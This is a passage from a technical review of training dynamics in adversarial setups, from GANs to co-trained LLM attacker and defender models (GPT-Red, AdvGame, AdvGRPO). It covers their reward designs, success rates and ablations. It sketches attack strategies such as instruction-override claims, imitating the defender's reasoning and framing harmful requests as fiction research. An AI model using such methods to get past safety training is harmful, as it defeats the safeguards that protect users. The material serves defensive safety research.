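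$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

which is the minimax loss of Goodfellow and colleagues in other notation. The discriminator's updates raise it and the generator's lower it.

Suppose the generator starts at $\theta = 1$ and the discriminator is flat. The discriminator tilts upwards, so that 1 scores higher than 0, and the generator moves left to get a lower score. When it reaches 0 it matches the data exactly, but the slope is then at its steepest and pushes the generator past 0 into negative numbers. The discriminator then tilts the other way, and the same thing happens in reverse.

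With a step size of $h$, simultaneous updates are

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\psi_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + h f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\theta_k$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, a correct generator and a flat discriminator. Close to it, $f'(\theta\psi)$ is almost constant at $f'(0) = 1/2$, and the direction of movement is the current position multiplied by the matrix

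$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with eigenvalues } \pm i f'(0)$$

The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so nothing pulls the two players toward equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, they would stay on the same circle forever, because the rate of change of $\theta^2+\psi^2$ is $2\theta(-f'\psi) + 2\psi(f'\theta) = 0$.

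With steps of a finite size they do worse. Squaring and adding the two updates gives

$$\theta_{k+1}^2+\psi_{k+1}^2 = \big(1+h^2 f'(\theta_k\psi_k)^2\big)\big(\theta_k^2+\psi_k^2\big)$$

so the distance grows at every step, whatever the step size. For $h = 0.1$ and $f' = 1/2$, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.0025. Over 1,000 steps the distance itself grows by a factor of $1.0025^{500} \approx 3.5$, while the pair goes round about eight times. Making the step ten times smaller and training ten times longer cuts the growth to 13%, but the pair still goes round eight times.

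The oscillation stops growing when the generator and the discriminator update alternately. The eigenvalues of a full round of updates then have absolute value exactly 1 for any reasonable step size, and Mescheder and colleagues found in simulation that the players follow a stable cycle. Giving the discriminator several updates per round only speeds up the cycle. The co-trained attackers and defenders of the previous section also take turns, so a steady cycle is the form of oscillation to look for in them.

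The Dirac-GAN is more realistic than it looks. Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges near equilibrium if the real and generated data are spread over the whole space of possible inputs. But photographs occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values, and outside that slice nothing in the loss flattens the discriminator, even when the generator is perfect. The substitute loss that most people use moves the Dirac-GAN toward equilibrium in the limit of tiny steps, but extremely slowly.

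### Friction from a gradient penalty

A zero-centred gradient penalty adds a cost for any slope in the discriminator. In the Dirac-GAN the cost is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, which adds $-h\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's update and works like friction. The eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

and their real part is now negative. With $\gamma = 0.1$ they are about $-0.05 \pm 0.497i$. At $h = 0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9925 on average, so after 1,000 steps the players are at $0.9925^{500} \approx 2.3\%$ of their starting distance, compared with 350% without the penalty.

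At $\gamma = 2f'(0) = 1$ the imaginary part disappears and the circling stops. A stronger penalty slows convergence. If the generator starts off target and the discriminator starts flat, then after 100 steps about 70% of the initial distance remains with $\gamma = 0.1$, 5% with $\gamma = 1$ and 60% with $\gamma = 5$. With $\gamma = 5$ the discriminator stays so flat that the generator moves slowly.

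For a real network, the penalty is the squared gradient of the discriminator's score, averaged over real samples. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rates are small enough. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from the data, along with some technical conditions. It doesn't cover training that starts far from equilibrium, but in their experiments the penalty also kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where training without it quickly collapsed.

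The gradient penalty can't be used unchanged in a red-teaming loop, because it needs a discriminator that learns and an input that can change gradually. The nearest thing those loops have is the KL penalty, which also pulls a player back towards a fixed point. In the Dirac-GAN, a pull on just one of the two players was enough to damp the cycle. But the gradient penalty pulls towards the equilibrium, where the discriminator should be flat anyway, while a KL penalty pulls towards the reference model, which may be far from any equilibrium of the original game. The KL penalty can therefore damp a cycle only by moving the point where training settles.

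### Changing the updates and not the loss

Other remedies leave the loss as it is. Applied to the Dirac-GAN near equilibrium, again with $h = 0.1$ and no penalty, they give these results:

| Method | Distance from equilibrium after 1,000 steps (start = 100%) |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 350% |
| Alternating updates | about 100% |
| Optimistic updates | 29% |
| Extragradient updates | 29% |
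| Simultaneous updates, average of all positions so far | 5% |

The table omits separate learning rates because they don't help here. With learning rates $h_g$ for the generator and $h_d$ for the discriminator, the eigenvalues of a simultaneous update are $1 \pm i f'(0)\sqrt{h_g h_d}$. Making the generator ten times slower and the discriminator ten times faster leaves the product $h_g h_d$ unchanged, so the spiral widens just as fast. Mescheder and colleagues also saw no benefit from separate rates in their simulations.

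This doesn't contradict the convergence proof of Heusel and colleagues, because the Dirac-GAN violates its assumptions. The proof requires both learning rates to shrink towards zero, the generator's faster, so that the generator eventually barely changes while the discriminator adapts. The gradients must change smoothly, which excludes networks built from the common ReLU units, and the weights must stay bounded. Most importantly, the discriminator must have a stable best reply to each fixed generator, and this reply must shift smoothly as the generator changes. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator has no best reply unless $\theta = 0$, because a steeper slope always separates $\theta$ from 0 a little better.

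The gradient penalty gives the discriminator the best response it lacked, which near equilibrium is $\psi = f'(0)\,\theta/\gamma$. A fast discriminator would then stay close to this line and lead the generator steadily to 0. Heusel and colleagues mention weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as a way to satisfy the assumption. Here the slope is the only weight, so weight decay and the gradient penalty are the same. Heusel and colleagues also note that with equal learning rates, theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to some possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

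A defender with a KL penalty does have a best reply to a fixed attacker, so separate learning rates may suit red-teaming better than the Dirac-GAN. The nearest experiment is Tava's run with the attacker at half the learning rate, but it measured the variety of attacks, not convergence.

Optimistic updates use the fact that the opponent is also learning by small steps, which makes its next move fairly predictable. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, replaced each player's gradient step with

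$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 2\eta\nabla_t - \eta\nabla_{t-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_t$ the current gradient. Written as $\eta\nabla_t + \eta(\nabla_t - \nabla_{t-1})$, the step is an ordinary one plus a correction for the direction in which the gradient has been changing. In the Dirac-GAN, the slope's push on the generator starts to weaken while the generator is still on its way round, and the correction makes it brake earlier.

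The extragradient method (Korpelevich, 1976) achieves much the same effect by looking ahead. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the new position, then returns to the old position and takes the real step with the new gradient. This needs two gradients per update, and with language models each gradient requires another batch of generated and judged text. The optimistic rule computes only one new gradient per update and reuses the previous one. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that extragradient's lookahead is easily confused with unrolling, the remedy for mode collapse that simulates only the discriminator's updates.

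The proofs concern simple games. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that in bilinear games, where the loss is $x^\top A y$ for some matrix $A$, optimistic updates bring the players themselves to an equilibrium and not just their average, while plain gradient steps can diverge from almost any starting point. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proves that the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially if $A$ is square and invertible. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extends convergence beyond bilinear games to all problems with a property it calls coherence, for which the optimistic method needs an extragradient step. Two large networks trained against each other cannot be shown to satisfy any of these conditions. Still, in experiments by Daskalakis and colleagues, optimistic updates got closer to the true distribution of simulated DNA sequences than several variants of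 gradient descent did, and also improved generated images.

Averaging is applied to the weights after training. Players that circle a point spend as much time on one side of it as on the other, so their average position is close to that point. Daskalakis and colleagues note that in convex-concave games, the average of both players' weights over $T$ steps comes within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of an equilibrium if the weights stay within bounds and the step size is also about $1/\sqrt{T}$. GANs are not convex-concave, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

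Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, compared this uniform average with an exponential moving average (EMA), which gradually forgets old weights:

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\theta_t$$

In a bilinear game the EMA never converges. It follows a smaller version of the same cycle, and this version is smaller when $\beta$ is closer to 1. Its size depends on how long the EMA's memory is compared with the cycle. The alternating Dirac-GAN takes about 126 steps to complete a cycle. An EMA with $\beta = 0.999$ has a memory of roughly 1,000 steps and reduces the cycle to 2% of its width, while one with $\beta = 0.95$ has a memory of roughly 20 steps and reduces it only to 72%.

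In their image experiments, the EMA usually did better than the uniform average, which still counts weights from early in training, when the generator was poor. The EMA also improved GANs that already used optimistic updates or a zero-centred gradient penalty. Yazıcı and colleagues take this as a sign that those methods keep cycling in real networks, despite the theoretical results for simple games. The average was kept outside the training loop, so it did not affect how the two networks trained.

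### What a flat win rate hides

Circling is easy to see in a game with two parameters, because one can plot them. With two language models, researchers mostly see the attack success rate or the win rate, and a flat curve is ambiguous. If both models improve at the same speed, the rate stays near 50% because each faces a stronger opponent as it improves. The rate also averages 50% if both keep circling through the same few strategies, or if neither learns anything. Evolutionary biologists call this problem the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) sets up a small testbed for studying it, in which language models write programs that try to crash one another in the game Core War.

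The solution is cross-play, which means saving checkpoints of both players during training and then playing each attacker checkpoint against earlier and later defenders. The invented figures below show what to look for. The columns give the attacker's age relative to the defender, in checkpoints, and the cells give attack success.

| | 3 older | 2 older | 1 older | Same age | 1 newer | 2 newer | 3 newer |
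|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players improving | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Both circling, back at the start after 4 checkpoints | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The improving run and the circling run look identical when each attacker faces the defender from its own checkpoint. They also look alike against the defender from one checkpoint earlier, which the attacker beats easily in both runs, so a test against the immediate predecessor can make a cycle look like progress. Against the defender from three checkpoints earlier, the improving attacker succeeds 95% of the time and the circling one only 10%. The circling run repeats every four checkpoints, so that old defender is in the same position as the next one, which will have learned to resist the attacker's current strategy.

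Researchers who evolve competing robots and programs have tested them against opponents from other generations since the 1990s. In a master tournament, described in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), the best individual of each generation plays the best opponents of all generations. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) distinguishes progress against earlier opponents from progress against both earlier and later ones, and also describes tests against opponents from a separate run. Opponents from a separate run serve as a validation set, because two models trained together can keep getting better against each other without getting better at anything else.

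Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues applied the tournament to GANs in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018). They saved 20 checkpoints from one training run on photographs of house numbers and had the discriminators judge samples from earlier and later generators. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), the resulting win rates tracked progress about as well as a score from a separately trained image classifier. The method is useful for text, where a comparable classifier may not exist.

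### GPT-Red: dips in a rising line

The GPT-Red experiments include a success curve and a cross-play test. For a controlled study, Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from an internal model without refusal training and the defender from a smaller GPT-5-series model. The tasks put an instruction in a high-priority message, and the attacker had to write a lower-priority message that got the defender to violate that instruction.

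Attack success rose and fell during training as the attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Wallace and colleagues call these dynamics healthy. But the success curve by itself would look much the same if the attacker were rotating through three old strategies, each of which the defender forgot while training against the other two.

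The cross-play result is evidence that the attacker was not just rotating through the same attacks. Later attacker checkpoints were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every defender checkpoint, old or new, whereas a rotating attacker would have lost to some of the older defenders. The attacks also grew more complex during training, starting with simple claims to override earlier instructions and only later including text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

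This is evidence about the attacker, and a defender could still be forgetting. But the defender's robustness on held-out tests climbed almost steadily over the run, and it ended up more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers, including frozen attackers that could try out drafts on it first. Success rates rose and fell, but both players made lasting progress, so this wasn't oscillation by the definition used for GANs, which requires that the players make no lasting progress.

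Some cycling may remain despite a nearly monotone cross-play result. A defender can become more robust overall and still lose its resistance to one particular trick for a few hundred steps, and the attacker would be rewarded for going back to it. Replaying old successful attacks, sorted by strategy, against later defender checkpoints would show whether fixed weaknesses return. The cross-play test covers one kind of task, at a scale of computation few others can match. Google DeepMind's debate experiments, on a quite different game, also found no clear cycling in cross-play.

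### AdvGame: separate models, preferences and averaged opponents

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) draws more directly on game theory. Its system, AdvGame, comes from Meta and trains an attacker and a defender at the same time instead of in turns. Unlike the roles in Self-RedTeam, the two share no weights. The reasoning is that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is already an unsafe defender.

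Each round starts from a request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker writes two versions of it, and the defender, which sees only the rewritten text, gives two replies to each. A judge model first discards any version that changes the intent of the original. It then compares replies in pairs, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores. The judge picks the more helpful reply to a harmless request and the better deflection of a harmful one. A deflection engages with the topic and offers safe related information without doing what the request asks.

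The attacker wins if the defender helps with something harmful or deflects something harmless. Paulus and colleagues did not simply reverse the defender's preferences, which would have made the game zero-sum, because the attacker could then win by getting the defender to produce gibberish. The judge compares two attacks using the defender's better reply to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. This borrows an idea from optimistic methods, though not their update rule, and it made the final defender slightly better.

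Both models learn from winners and losers by direct preference optimization (DPO). For any reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $m(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive if the current defender makes the reply more probable than the reference model does. With winning reply $y_w$ and losing reply $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta\,(m(y_w)-m(y_l))}\big)$$

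Training lowers the loss by making the winner more probable relative to the loser than it was under the reference model. The constant $\beta$, 0.1 here, corresponds to the strength of the KL penalty. A variant called IPO uses a squared loss instead.

An EMA of the attacker writes the attacks and an EMA of the defender writes the replies, while the current models learn from the results. DPO allows this because it needs only a winning and a losing text, whichever model wrote them. GRPO in its usual form uses samples from the policy it is updating. Paulus and colleagues keep the averaged models at the end of training.

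With the open model Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, the success rate of the fixed set of attacks in the WildJailbreak benchmark fell from 69.6% for the original model to 8.5%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam's defender. The Qwen defender kept its general knowledge and still helped with 94.4% of harmless requests that resemble attacks. A Llama 3.1 defender became about as safe, with an attack success rate of 6.4% on the benchmark, but it helped with only 69.9% of those harmless requests, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues put this down to a weaker attacker, which produced too few convincing examples of harmless requests that look harmful.

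They then changed one part at a time, using the Qwen model. The first two columns measure usefulness (higher is better), and the other three show attack success in percent (lower is better).

| Version | IFBench | Arena-Hard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system (DPO) | 30.7 | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| IPO instead of DPO | 29.2 | 64.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
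| Attacker learns only the output format | 29.9 | 61.8 | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 29.2 | 56.3 | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No EMA: current models write the texts | 27.3 | 60.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO, current models write the texts | 29.3 | 51.5 | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| GRPO, EMA models write the texts | 32.6 | 56.4 | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 |

Removing the EMA hurt the DPO version more than any other single change. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, most of the way back to the untrained defender's rate.

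With GRPO, the defender's reward fluctuated strongly, and on validation prompts it became erratic and declined. The algorithm may not be the only cause, because this version also used a judge that scored replies one at a time, and with that judge DPO did even worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak (30.8% attack success against 22.3%). A pairwise judge made the GRPO defender safer but less useful. On Llama, the GRPO defender was too cautious rather than too permissive. Attack success on WildJailbreak dropped to 1.5%, but the defender helped with fewer than half of the harmless requests that resemble attacks. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning and rewards might improve GRPO.

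### Whether the average damps a cycle

The no-EMA result could be the Dirac-GAN's behavior at the scale of a language model, with the attacker and defender circling an equilibrium and averaging damping the motion. This explanation depends on whether AdvGame has an equilibrium for them to circle.

The game between attacker and defender doesn't oscillate in its idealized form, where the defender can choose its reply to each prompt independently and knows the original request. Paulus and colleagues show that each prompt then has one best reply, however often the attacker sends it. The defender can learn these replies whatever the attacker does, and once the attacker has adapted to them, neither model needs to change further. The discriminator of the Dirac-GAN has no such fixed target, because its best slope changes sign with $\theta$.

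The real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to guess the intent behind it, which can bring the cycle back. For example, if the attacker can present any request as research for a thriller, it does best to present harmful requests this way as long as the defender answers them. Once the defender deflects them, the attacker does better to present harmless requests this way, since the defender now turns those away by mistake. As the defender goes back to answering thriller requests, the harmful ones start to work again. A defender that could reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones would end the cycle, so AdvGame may cycle to the extent that its defender confuses the two.

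Even if AdvGame does cycle, the usual argument for averaging doesn't carry over. Yazıcı and colleagues averaged outside the training loop, whereas AdvGame's models train on text generated by the averaged models. In the Dirac-GAN, averaging inside the loop makes the cycling worse. If each player responds to the other's EMA with $\beta = 0.95$, the distance from equilibrium grows more than fourfold in 100 steps, compared with 13% for ordinary simultaneous updates. Each player is reacting to where the other was about twenty steps ago, and this delay widens the cycle. AdvGame also has a pull towards the reference model, which the Dirac-GAN lacks, so the comparison doesn't predict that AdvGame will diverge. But any benefit from averaging inside the loop needs a different explanation from the one that works for images.

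The average also covers only a short window. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means about 20 steps, in runs of up to 1,000. (Taken literally, their formula puts 95% of the weight on the newest model, so the average would barely lag.) Averaging over 20 steps can flatten only quick cycles. If damping were the mechanism, the decay rate should matter a good deal, but they saw no large differences in a small initial sweep.

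The theory that inspired the design also doesn't explain the effect. In Nash-MD, each player responds to a mixture of its latest version and the reference model, and the convergence proof holds for players that choose every reply independently. The EMA is a substitute for this mixture that takes little compute. It starts as the reference model, but with a memory of 20 steps, less than 1% of the reference model is left in it after 100 steps.

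The GRPO runs are harder to interpret. In these runs, the EMA raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%, with the game otherwise unchanged. A remedy for oscillation should help under either learning rule. But GRPO may suffer from learning on text that another model wrote, which could hide a benefit from steadier opponents.

Paulus and colleagues offer a more general explanation: a model that learns from its own latest output may overfit to recent changes, and the average smooths them out. This overfitting could happen to a single model with no opponent. The average may also have helped because they keep it as the final model, and averaging the last few updates removes some of the noise from individual batches. If the run without EMA kept its unaveraged final weights, the ablation removed both effects at once.

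On balance, the evidence points away from damped cycles, though no cross-play test of AdvGame's checkpoints exists to confirm this. A cheaper experiment would be to remove the EMA from the version in which the attacker learned only the output format. The defender had almost no opponent to adapt to in that version, and it still did well with the EMA in place. If removing the EMA raised attack success as much as it did in the full version, the instability would have to come from the way the defender learns rather than from the attacker.

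## Imbalance: when one model wins so often that the other stops learning

The Dirac-GAN's two players circle because neither keeps an advantage for long. Training can also fail when one player does keep its advantage, and in GANs that player is usually the discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that with the original loss, the generator can learn less from the discriminator the closer the discriminator comes to perfection, even though a better discriminator might seem more useful for training.

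### The vanishing gradient

Take the Dirac-GAN's data again. Every real sample is the number 0 and every generated sample is the number $\theta$, but this time the discriminator can be any function, not just a straight line. Unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, the best discriminator outputs 1 at 0 and 0 at $\theta$, and it is always right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two, in which both numbers have probability 1/2:

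$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\log\frac{1}{1/2} + \tfrac12\log\frac{1}{1/2} = \log 2$$

The result is the same for every nonzero $\theta$. The generator's loss, $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, is therefore 0 whether $\theta$ is 100 or 0.001, and it drops to $-\log 4$ only when $\theta$ is exactly 0. Because the gradient is zero at every other value, gradient descent cannot move $\theta$ toward 0.

Arjovsky and Bottou showed that image GANs are in much the same position. Like real pictures, generated ones lie on a thin sheet in the space of possible pixel values, because the generator usually turns a short list of random numbers into a much longer list of pixels. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any sizeable area, just as two curves on a page normally cross only at isolated points. A discriminator can therefore separate them perfectly and still be flat around almost every sample. If the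 actual discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of this perfect one, in both its values and its slopes, the generator's gradient is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the generated pictures respond to the generator's weights. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, so does the gradient.

They also tested this by training an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing the generator, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator with 25 passes, whose pictures were already good. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. With this loss, the generator gets inaccurate feedback if the discriminator's training is stopped early, and almost no feedback if the discriminator is trained well.

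### Two ways to restore the signal

The common substitute loss, in which the generator maximizes $\log D$, was meant to solve this problem. The straight-line discriminator of the Dirac-GAN shows what it changes. With slope $\psi$, that discriminator's estimate that $\theta$ is real is $D = 1/(1+e^{\psi\theta})$. The gradient on $\theta$ then has size $\psi D$ under the minimax loss and $\psi(1-D)$ under the substitute. For a generator at $\theta = 1$:

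| Slope $\psi$ | Estimate $D$ | Gradient, minimax loss | Gradient, substitute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 10.0 |

As the discriminator becomes more certain that generated samples are fake, the gradient of the generator's minimax loss shrinks toward zero, while the gradient of the substitute (non-saturating) loss approaches the slope of the discriminator's logit in size. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) likewise found that the substitute loss kept its gradient when the real and generated data were two widely separated bell curves.

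But a gradient that grows with the discriminator's confidence can make the generator's updates too large. With a step size of 0.1, a slope of 50 would move the generator from 1 to −4. Arjovsky and Bottou found that as the new discriminator improved in their image GANs, the gradients became larger and noisier, and updating the generator with them made the pictures worse. They attribute this to the gradient of $\log D$, which is the slope of $D$ divided by $D$. Near a perfect discriminator both are close to zero, so small errors in either can change the ratio enormously. If the errors are independent random noise, the ratio has infinite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but the experiment does not rely on it.

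Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, changed what the generator minimizes. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For the two points it is simply $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the generator approaches the data. Computing the distance directly is impractical for images, but it has an equivalent form:

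$$W = \max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)]$$

The maximum is over all functions $f$ whose slope never exceeds 1. A network called the Wasserstein critic (unrelated to a debate critic) replaces the discriminator and learns $f$. For the two points, the best $f$ falls with slope 1 from 0 towards $\theta$, so the generator always receives a gradient of size 1 that moves it towards the data.

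The limit on the slope makes it safe to train the critic close to its optimum. An ordinary discriminator can keep lowering its loss by making its output a sharper step, flat on both sides. The Wasserstein critic can't do this, so its optimum is a steady slope between the two distributions, and extra training makes that slope more accurate. Arjovsky and colleagues used five critic updates for each generator update and no longer had to balance the two networks carefully. Enforcing the limit in a large network is also difficult.

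They also argued that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because the generator collapses in response to a fixed discriminator. That claim seems too strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists mode collapse among the problems that the Wasserstein objective does not remove, and adds that a neural critic is not guaranteed to have found the best $f$.

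### When every attempt earns the same reward

In GRPO, the equivalent of a flat loss is a group of outputs that all receive the same reward, which gives each an advantage of zero. If an attacker makes eight independent attempts at the same request, each with a 1% chance of success, all eight fail with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%.

| Chance of success per attempt | All 8 fail | All 8 succeed | Groups with a learning signal |
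|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | under 0.1% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 43% | 57% |

The table is symmetrical, so a lopsided game stops the winner from learning as well as the loser. If the defender's reward is 1 minus the attacker's, then when all eight attacks in a group fail, the defender's eight replies all earn the same reward. A defender that always wins therefore has nothing to learn from its victories.

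The signal becomes rare but not weak, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies a rare success when one occurs. A single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$, while each success in an evenly split group gets only 1.

Tava's co-training runs, whose attackers had no head start, show this effect in real data. With 16 attempts per request, 39% of groups carried a signal in the first three updates, when the median success rate was 4%. In the last three, when the median was 40%, 89% did. If every request had been equally hard, these figures would have been about 50% and almost 100%. The shortfall suggests that attempts nearly always failed on some requests and nearly always succeeded on others, so an average success rate overstates how many groups carry a signal.

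As with the vanishing gradient, the scores don't let the learner tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. If a GAN's discriminator is flat around every sample, drawing more samples doesn't help the generator. More attempts do help an attacker, because it learns by comparing them rather than from a gradient through the defender, but with a 1% success rate it needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

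For the same reason, the advice to train the Wasserstein critic as well as possible does not apply to defenders. Nothing like the critic's limit on slopes stops a defender from refusing every attack in the same way, and the attacker then has no differences between responses to learn from.

A graded reward comes closest to the Wasserstein distance because it can give partial credit to a reply that partly complies, but it still scores all flat refusals alike. In GPT-Red, when the attacker tested a draft, Wallace and colleagues often showed it the defender's reply along with the probabilities that the defender had assigned to its tokens. The attacker could use these probabilities to tell that one failed draft came closer than another, though it still has to interpret them.

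### AdvGRPO: more rewards, slow turns and a head start

AdvGRPO, the co-training system of Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, includes several measures against this problem. The attack reward $\mathcal A$ is graded, not all-or-nothing. The judge gives the defender's reply three marks from 0 to 10: $a$ for how well the reply matches the harmful request, $c$ for how harmful it is and $d$ for how detailed it is. The reward combines them:

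$$\mathcal A = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

Because $a$ multiplies the rest, an off-topic reply gives the attacker no reward. A second reward, $\mathcal P$, has the same form but scores how faithful the attack is to the original request, how well it follows the assigned strategy and how coherent it is. When eight attacks are all refused, their $\mathcal A$ scores are all near zero, but their $\mathcal P$ scores can still differ, so the attacker continues to learn. It then learns to write clearer and more faithful attacks, which may or may not bring it closer to success.

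Attackers that reason before writing get a third reward, $\mathcal T$, for reasoning that stays focused on the task. Models with safety training often abandon the task while reasoning. One such attacker started with $\mathcal T$ near zero and a success rate of 0% on the AdvBench test requests. The reward began to rise after about ten steps, and the trained attacker succeeded on 79.1% of the requests.

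Adding these rewards together before GRPO compares them can obscure the one that matters. Suppose four attacks have $\mathcal A$ scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 and $\mathcal P$ scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, with $\mathcal P$ given a weight of 0.5. The totals are 0.45, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.35. The fourth attack, the only one that made any progress, is below average and becomes less likely. AdvGRPO uses a variant called GDPO, which normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. This gives about −0.08, −1.08, −0.08 and 1.23, so the fourth attack ranks highest.

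The attacker first trains for up to 200 steps against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. It then trains against the defender, Qwen2.5-7B, with the two models alternating every ten steps. At the start of this second stage, the attacker earns high rewards and the defender performs poorly. The defender gradually catches up, and the rewards fluctuate until they level off after about 500 steps.

Removing a model's refusals does not replace the first stage, because a model that is willing to attack still has to learn how. In single-message attacks on GPT-4.1, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 23.3% of the AdvBench test requests, a version with its safety training removed on 22.5%, and the trained attacker on 79.1%.

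### What the head start is worth

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained each version for 300 steps from three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the seeds, in percent. The first four columns show attack success against the final defender (lower is better). XSTest measures how often the defender helps with harmless requests that sound harmful, and MMLU measures its general knowledge (higher is better for both).

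| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | WildGuardTest | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 73.3 ± 0.2 |
| Rewards added before normalizing | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 96.8 ± 2.1 | 73.3 ± 0.1 |
| Turns of one step, not ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 96.3 ± 1.0 | 73.5 ± 0.1 |
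| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 | 96.9 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 0.1 |

When the attacker had no head start, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender also ended up less safe, with attacks on WildJailbreak succeeding 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% for the full system. This is consistent with a defender learning little when it wins nearly every exchange.

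With only three seeds per version, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about ten points, so the evidence for it is weak. Two runs at 22% and one at 52% would produce roughly the mean and spread reported for the version without the head start, so a single bad run could account for the whole difference. The larger spread may be the more interesting result, since it would mean that co-training without a head start usually works but occasionally fails badly. But even a threefold difference in standard deviation would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the results are normally distributed. The difference is in the same direction on all four benchmarks, which adds some support, but only a limited amount because they test the same three defenders.

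The defender also did not literally stop learning. Before training, 85.9% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it. Training cut that rate by well over half even without the head start, which improved the result further.

In a separate comparison using single runs of the full system, 21.2% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against a defender trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, compared with 31.7% for one trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker. A stronger attacker seems to produce a better defender, whether its strength comes from prior training or from size.

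The length of the turns made little difference. One-step turns raised attack success by about one point on WildJailbreak and five on Do Anything Now, but both differences were within the variation between seeds. The experiment compared only turn lengths, so it doesn't show whether taking turns is better than updating both models at once.

An uneven schedule can probably replace a head start. Tava's attacker started untrained, but it was a much larger model than the defender and got two updates for each small defender update. Tava's rule was to skip any attacker update with fewer than 64 usable attacks, and no update fell below that number. Tava later counted 82,240 attacks with a nonzero advantage out of 110,592 over the three runs. But the attacker won more and more often, so the same schedule might favor it too much in a longer run.

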